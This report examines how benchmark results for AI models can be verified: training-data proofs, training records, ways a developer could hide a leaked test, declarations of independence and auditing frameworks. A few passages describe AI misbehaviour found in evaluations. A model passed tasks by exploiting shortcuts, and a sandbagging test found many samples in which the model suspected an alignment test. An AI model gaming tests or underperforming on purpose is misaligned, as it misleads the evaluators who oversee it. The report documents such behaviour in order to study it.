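Using 1% of the data, the checks on memory and order add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and retraining adds more. Choi and colleagues simulated attacks on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and studied the memory effect in other models with up to 1 billion parameters.

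In one attack, the developer hides what happened early in a training run by reporting the beginning of a different run in its place. The weights jump where the two runs meet, and the checkpoints after the jump show no memorization of the data reported before it. A developer can hide the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these fail the memorization check. The checks also detected cases where the developer had not trained on some of the data it claimed to have used.

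A leaked test is the opposite case, because the developer has trained on more data than it reports. The memory check covers only the reported data, so it misses the addition. Retraining can reveal the addition, but only if the verifier picks the right part of the run. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried was 5% of the data between two checkpoints, or about 25 million tokens. A test of 500 items with 200 tokens each has only 100,000 tokens, about 250 times fewer. Choi and colleagues warn that their method does not address small additions.

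An evaluator who suspects a leak has the advantage of knowing which text to look for, and could measure how well each checkpoint predicts the test items to see whether there is a sudden improvement. Choi and colleagues did not try this on a leak of that size, and a single copy might improve the predictions too little to detect.

The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, which few commercial developers are likely to accept. It does not work for reinforcement learning, a common way to train reasoning models, because much of the data does not exist until the model produces it.

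### Recording the training as it happens

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a system that keeps a record during training and does not reveal the data itself. A model learns through a long series of updates, each of which uses one batch of data to adjust the weights. For every update, the system records:

1. a fingerprint of the weights before the update, which is a short code computed from them;
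2. hashes of the data in the batch;
3. a fingerprint of the weights afterwards.

The system signs each entry and includes in it a hash of the previous one, so the developer can add entries but cannot change old ones without breaking the chain. The model's fingerprint at the end of one update must match its fingerprint at the start of the next, so the developer cannot add unrecorded training between entries.

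The developer could still report one batch and train on another. To catch this, the system repeats a random 1% of updates using the reported data and compares the results. It chooses which updates to repeat only after it has recorded them, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones will go unchecked.

Anyone with the record can then check whether a particular text was in the reported data. The system hashes every run of, say, 50 tokens in each batch. The evaluator hashes the runs of 50 tokens in a test item and looks for those hashes in the record. If they are there, the model trained on that text. Otherwise, the text was absent from the reported data, and the random checks provide evidence that the report is complete. The evaluator can compute the hashes on its own computer, so it doesn't have to show a hidden item to the developer.

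What the system can certify depends on what the developer releases:

| What the developer releases | Can it certify which data the model trained on? | Can it certify that test items were absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, training procedure and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, but not training data | No | Yes |
| Only access through an online service | No | No |

An evaluator needs a model's weights to confirm that a training record belongs to it. If the evaluator can only use the model through an online service, the developer could supply an accurate record from a different model. The need for weights excludes most leading commercial systems, which are also the hardest to check in other ways.

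An enclave might solve this by comparing the weights with the record without revealing the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify claims about training and run tests that keep each side's material private. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) instead train the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the model to its training data. The evaluator then relies on the chip's manufacturer rather than on recording software on the developer's machines.

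Liu and Sharma tested their system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They replaced, added and removed training text throughout a run, and the system almost always detected changes at least as large as those that had affected a model's behaviour in earlier studies of deliberate poisoning. It also detected attempts to alter a finished model while keeping its fingerprint the same, except for changes that had almost no effect on the output.

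The recording software is a possible weak point because the developer controls the computers it runs on. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make it hard to alter, and assume the developer cannot get around this. They gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, which failed to forge a valid record in eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full professional security audit. A developer with a valuable product to protect could also try for much longer.

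### How a small leak could escape the record

The simulated attacks spread the changes evenly through training, which gives the random checks many chances to find them. A developer who wanted to hide a leaked test would do better to put it into as few updates as possible. If the system repeats a share *q* of the updates, and *k* of them contain unreported data, the chance of catching at least one is

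1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

This assumes that repeating an update always exposes the unreported data. The results are:

| Updates with unreported data | Chance of detection with 1% repeated | With 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, each update used about 490,000 tokens, so the 100,000-token test would fit into one update. A single copy might not raise the score much. But even 100 copies would fill only about 20 updates, and if the system repeated 1% of updates, the developer would escape detection about four times out of five. Repeating 10% would catch most such attempts but slow training. An evaluator who relies on a training record should therefore ask what share of updates the system repeated.

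The record also starts only when the developer turns the system on. A developer could train a model on the test, use the result as the starting point for a new run, and produce an accurate record of everything after that. Liu and Sharma give the verifier access to the starting weights but do not guarantee what those weights contain. The verifier can check that supposedly random weights look random, but if the weights come from an existing model, the evaluator also needs that model's record.

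### Why an exact search misses a paraphrase

A training record misses reworded copies, just as an ordinary word search does. For example, a test item might contain "A patient develops a rash after taking amoxicillin" while the training data contains "After taking amoxicillin, a patient develops a rash". If the record has a hash for every run of six words, the two sentences have no hashes in common, and a search would correctly show that the exact sentence is absent.

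The evaluator cannot search the hashes for near matches, because a small change in the text produces an unrelated hash. It could search for paraphrases and translations of each item, but it could not anticipate them all. Searching by meaning requires the training text, which the evaluator has only if the developer releases it. This limitation matters because Abbas and colleagues found that training on translated test questions can raise scores substantially.

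Information about a test can also reach a model through another model. Suppose a developer trains model A on the test and then uses A to write practice problems for model B. The record for B may show no test items, even though the practice problems reflect what A learned from the test. For the same reason, a record cannot rule out that the developer used test scores to choose between versions.

The table below summarises what each kind of evidence can support. None of this evidence shows that the test items are good or that the evaluator is impartial, since an enclave will run a test just as securely when the answer key is wrong.

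| Claim | Evidence | What readers still have to trust | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer did not see the items during the test | Enclave attestation, encrypted uploads and code that both sides approved | The chip's manufacturer, whoever verified the attestation, and any code that nobody inspected | Hide code that sends out the prompts, or exploit a hardware flaw |
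| The named software ran | Signed hashes that match reproducible builds | The manufacturer's signing keys and the people who reviewed the source code | Exploit a fault in the approved software |
| Customers use the model that took the test | Matching hashes of the weights, software and system prompt in a public log | The manufacturer, and customers who check the hashes | Give another model to customers who do not check |
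| The model was finished before the items existed | A dated hash of the weights, confirmed at the test | The evaluator's account of when it wrote the items | Train on older material that contains the answers |
| The developer reported its training data truthfully | A Proof-of-Training-Data transcript and partial retraining | The verifier's choice of what to retrain | Add a small amount of data in one part of the run |
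| The exact items were absent from training | A Training Witnesses record and the model's weights | The recording software and the starting weights | Put the items into a few updates, or start from a contaminated model |
| No paraphrase or translation was in training | A search by meaning through the full training data | The completeness of the data and the quality of the search | Use wording that the search misses, or pass on the information through another model |

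## What declarations of independence can establish

An enclave can show that a test ran as described, but not who paid for it or whether the evaluator hopes to work for the developer. Readers depend on a declaration of independence for that information. This is a signed statement by the evaluator or the developer about funding, access, earlier exposure to the test items and control over publication.

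"We are fully independent" is a poor declaration because nobody can check it. "The developer paid us $150,000 under a contract dated 3 March and had no right to block this report" is much better, because anyone with the contract and the bank records can find out whether it is true. A useful declaration consists of narrow statements like this:

| Statement | What could confirm it | What the records could miss |
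|---|---|---|
| Who paid, how much and on what terms | The contract, payment records and the evaluator's accounts | A spoken promise of later work |
| Who wrote the items and who owns them | Contributor agreements, dated drafts and interviews with the writers | A writer who had already shown the problem to someone else |
| Who saw the items, and when | Access logs and records of files sent | A conversation, or a photograph of a screen |
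| Whether the developer could choose the tests, rerun them or block publication | The contract, emails and the log of runs | Informal pressure |
| Which staff have ties to the developer or its competitors | Employment and shareholding records, and a signed statement from each person | Job talks that nobody mentions |
| Which earlier versions of the system took the same items | The evaluator's log, compared with the developer's usage records | Runs on a copy that nobody logged |

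Records are much better at proving that something happened than that it did not. If a log shows that a developer's engineer opened the answer key on 4 May, the engineer had access to it. If the log has no such entry, the engineer may still have heard about a problem in conversation. Interviews can fill some gaps. A few calls to FrontierMath's writers would have revealed that many did not know OpenAI was involved. But interviews may not reveal a conversation that both participants have agreed to keep secret.

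Documents also cannot show that the hope of further work left an evaluator's judgement unaffected. Evaluators make many decisions that could reasonably go either way. If 20 of 500 answers are borderline, an evaluator who accepts them all reports a score 4 points higher than one who rejects them all. Some decisions matter far more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. METR first estimated this length at about 13 hours of human work, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified the tasks that the model had passed by exploiting shortcuts.

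A second evaluator can check grading decisions by regrading a sample of answers without knowing which system wrote them. If the first evaluator's grades differ mostly in favour of the developer who paid for the evaluation, readers have reason to doubt that evaluator. Regrading cannot show whether the first evaluator chose an easier test.

### What current frameworks ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by AVERI, proposes regular safety audits of the leading developers. Lead auditors could not hold shares directly in the company they audit, and other staff would have to disclose theirs. People who move between an auditor and a developer could not work on that developer's audits during a cooling-off period.

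The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs. The forum published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In September 2026 it published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar those companies from owning or governing such evaluators, having other significant business with them, or making any payment "contingent on the evaluator's findings".

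The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes its members' practices instead of setting rules. The *Best Practice* document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 and OpenAI's playbook from May deal mainly with how to run a test.

| Framework | Independence | Disclosure | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
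| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors "free from commercial or political influence" | "disclosure of any financial or advisory ties", with public registers | A proposed oversight body that could revoke accreditation |
| AEF-1 | The developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" | The evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest" | The evaluator completes a checklist |
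| International Network | No rule | Records of settings, runs and changes to the test; no rule on funding | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | "independence of judgment" | Methods, results and limitations; no rule on funding | Nobody |
| OpenAI's playbook | No rule | The claim, the system, the budget and checks on validity; no rule on funding | Nobody |

The frameworks also differ on who should protect held-out items. OpenAI tells evaluators to prefer "private or newly constructed tasks where possible" and to check whether models can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of items for the final score and using most of the rest to adjust the test. On a 500-item test, the final score would use 100 to 150 items, so a score near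 50% would have a standard error of 4 or 5 points.

Both documents leave the work to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues say the developer should also promise not to "view, retain, or train on evaluation inputs and outputs" without the auditor's consent. A declaration should include this promise, signed by the developer. The Frontier Model Forum gives no rule on held-out items.

The forum's report also allows some open-ended tests to involve "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the developer's own testing teams. Brundage and colleagues reject internal auditors as too close to the company. Both groups have an interest in whether auditors must come from outside. If outside auditors were required, the forum's members would have to give them access, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators that could do the audits, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research.

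### When the contract limits the declaration

An evaluator's contract may prevent it from truthfully signing a full declaration of independence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires testers to submit their work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the quoted clause does not limit OpenAI's approval to those grounds. A tester with this contract could not truthfully declare that OpenAI had no power to block the tester's report.

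Another excerpt makes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential, so the tester may need OpenAI's permission even to describe the restriction. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these clauses, since few readers would otherwise know about them. It also offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and promises that no payment depends on the results.

Another excerpted clause lets researchers publish noncommercial work, without approval, about what they learn from a publicly released version of the technology. An evaluator with that clause could repeat a test after release and publish the results, but repeating a held-out benchmark means sending the same items to the developer's servers a second time.

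The easiest fix is to agree on the declaration before signing the contract. The evaluator drafts the lines it wants to publish, and the developer gives written permission to publish them. If the developer refuses a line, the evaluator can turn down the work, or leave the line out and explain why.

### Ties that a checklist can miss

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks for loopholes in AEF-1. The checklist's employment question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who starts there next month, can truthfully answer no.

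Bak-Coleman gives examples from two METR reports. In the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the checklist entry was "No" even though one member of the assessment team was in talks with the company about a job. METR reported the talks in its own disclosure section, so it seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. In the report on OpenAI, the checklist did not mention that one contributor had recently left the company.

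Medical and scientific journals have for years asked about competing interests from the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, counts any from the 48 months before submission. An AI evaluator could use the same period and add a question about job offers and talks.

AEF-1 bars the tested developer from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that this clause does not bar a competitor from doing so. A competitor's shares in the evaluator would only have to be disclosed. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its embedded assessors would include Goodfire, an AI company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers of an unflattering report on OpenAI would want to know about the investment. The AI Evaluator Forum's later letter is stricter because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though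 it might still allow a small stake.

Evaluators can limit the role of people with conflicts of interest as well as disclose the conflicts. Bak-Coleman describes a rule that two American heart associations use for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee of the developer advise on software settings but not grade answers or decide which items are faulty.

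Conflicts of interest can also lower a score. An evaluator who campaigns for tighter AI laws may prefer an alarming result on a safety test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for more research on how to assess political and ideological conflicts, which rarely leave payment records.

### How financial auditing handles the same problem

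Companies also hire and pay the accountants who audit their books. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB sets standards for auditors of publicly traded companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

American auditors do not decide alone which ties matter, because the Securities and Exchange Commission defines the financial, employment and business relationships that impair independence (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Sarbanes-Oxley also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes applying this rule to AI, so that evaluators could not sell developers advice on fixing faults the evaluators had just found.

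Some rules from finance don't work well for AI. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from five developers gets 20% from each. If each pays $1 million, the evaluator needs about $1.7 million from elsewhere to meet a 15% limit and $5 million to meet a 10% limit. When few people have the right skills, cooling-off periods also exclude evaluators who are hard to replace. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. They concede that the lead auditor might then lead in name only, while the subcontractor does the real work.

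The main lesson from finance is that someone has to inspect the files. Brundage and colleagues want governments to back a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI. Until one exists, they suggest that companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for independent watchdogs, which could check whether published assessments meet AEF-1. A watchdog without legal powers could compare a declaration with public records, but it could not demand to see the contract.

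An inspector could also ask a second auditor to repeat the work. Unlike rereading a ledger, repeating a held-out test on a closed model exposes the items again. The inspector should therefore regrade the stored answers first, and rerun the test only if those answers raise doubts.

Even with inspection, financial auditors depend on the companies that choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this has caused recurring problems, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying AI auditors by the end of 2026.

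### Whether evaluators should take developers' money

Critics object to developers' control over who does the testing. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims depend on companies' own tests or on "company-selected vendors". In a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence made the similar point that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

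The best argument for refusing developers' money is that disclosure does not remove bias. An evaluator who depends on a client may resolve every doubtful case in the client's favour without noticing, and readers who know about the payment still cannot tell how much to discount the score. An evaluator who never meets the developer's staff also has fewer chances to leak information about the test. An outside evaluator's name makes a flattering result more persuasive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

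Some critics object to indirect ties to developers as well as direct payments. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the AI Evaluator Forum's members to a small group of charities and people, some of whom have worked at AI companies. A rule against taking developers' money would not cover these ties, and a donor may also own shares in a developer.

Defenders of cooperation reply that evaluators who keep their distance miss important evidence. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by making it appear that high scores might block its release. The model's answers showed little sign that it did so. But Apollo also reviewed the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that 52% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0%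 of samples without the incentive. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this suspicion.

Money also affects the quality of the test. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models process up to 100 million tokens of text in a set of hacking tests, instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59%. An evaluator who could afford only the lower limit would have underestimated the models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators who work inside companies may achieve little if they lack access or resources.

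Evaluators have the strongest case for access when they test the safety of unreleased models. A held-out benchmark for a model already on sale requires much less access. The evaluator can pay the normal price, ask the developer in writing for advice on settings, and publish the reply. For most benchmarks of this kind, an evaluator who refuses developers' money loses some funding but little information.

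### Pooled funding

Pooled funding would end the direct financial tie between a developer and the evaluator that tests its models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because charitable funding is too small and unpredictable. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle funding, accreditation and independence.

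Suppose five developers each pay $4 million a year into a fund, which assigns accredited evaluators by lot. A developer that dislikes a result cannot withhold the evaluator's next fee. But it could leave the fund and take a fifth of the budget with it, so the developers should commit their money several years in advance. All five might also prefer easier tests, and Tech Policy Press suggests that their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, should start the fund. So people from outside the industry would need to control the fund's board, and some of the money should preferably come from governments or charities.

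Pooled funding cannot remove a developer's control over access. An evaluator with guaranteed funding may still soften a report to keep access to the developer's next unreleased model. To prevent this, developers would have to agree to admit whichever accredited evaluator the fund sends.

### A model declaration

The following draft is for a 500-item test of a closed model. A line is "verifiable" if an inspector with full access to both sides' files could confirm it, and "partly verifiable" if the inspector could detect some false statements but not all.

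| Declaration | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer paid us $150,000 and gave us $40,000 in computing credits, together 6% of our annual income. | Verifiable | Contract, bank records and accounts |
| 2. No payment or future work depends on the result. | Partly verifiable | The contract, which would not record a spoken promise |
| 3. The developer could point out factual errors but had no right to change, delay or block this report. | Verifiable | Contract |
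| 4. Eleven people wrote the items, knowing who was paying. We own the items. | Verifiable | Contributor agreements and interviews |
| 5. Before the test, only six of our staff, the writers and two outside reviewers had seen any items. | Partly verifiable | Access logs and interviews |
| 6. We chose the items and settings before testing began. | Verifiable | A dated hash of the items and the test plan |
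| 7. Two earlier versions of this system took the same items, in January and March. The developer learned only their total scores. | Partly verifiable | Our log, the developer's usage records and emails |
| 8. In the past four years, one member of the team has worked for the developer and another has discussed a job there. Neither graded answers. | Partly verifiable | Employment records, signed statements and grading logs |
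| 9. No member of the team, or of their immediate family, holds shares directly in the developer or a competitor. | Partly verifiable | Signed statements and shareholding records |
| 10. An outside evaluator regraded 100 answers without knowing which system wrote them and agreed with us on 97. | Verifiable | Both sets of grades |
| 11. The developer did not keep the prompts or train on them. (Signed by the developer.) | Partly verifiable | Server and training records |
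| 12. Nobody told the developer what the items contained. (Signed by both.) | A matter of trust | None that could settle it |
| 13. The hope of further work did not affect our judgement. | A matter of trust | None, though line 10 could reveal biased grading |

The last two lines are still worth signing. If an email about the items surfaces later, the people who signed line 12 cannot claim that they were never asked, and the contract can make a false statement a breach with a stated penalty. The lead evaluator should sign by name. Brundage and colleagues note that research on financial audits found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results.
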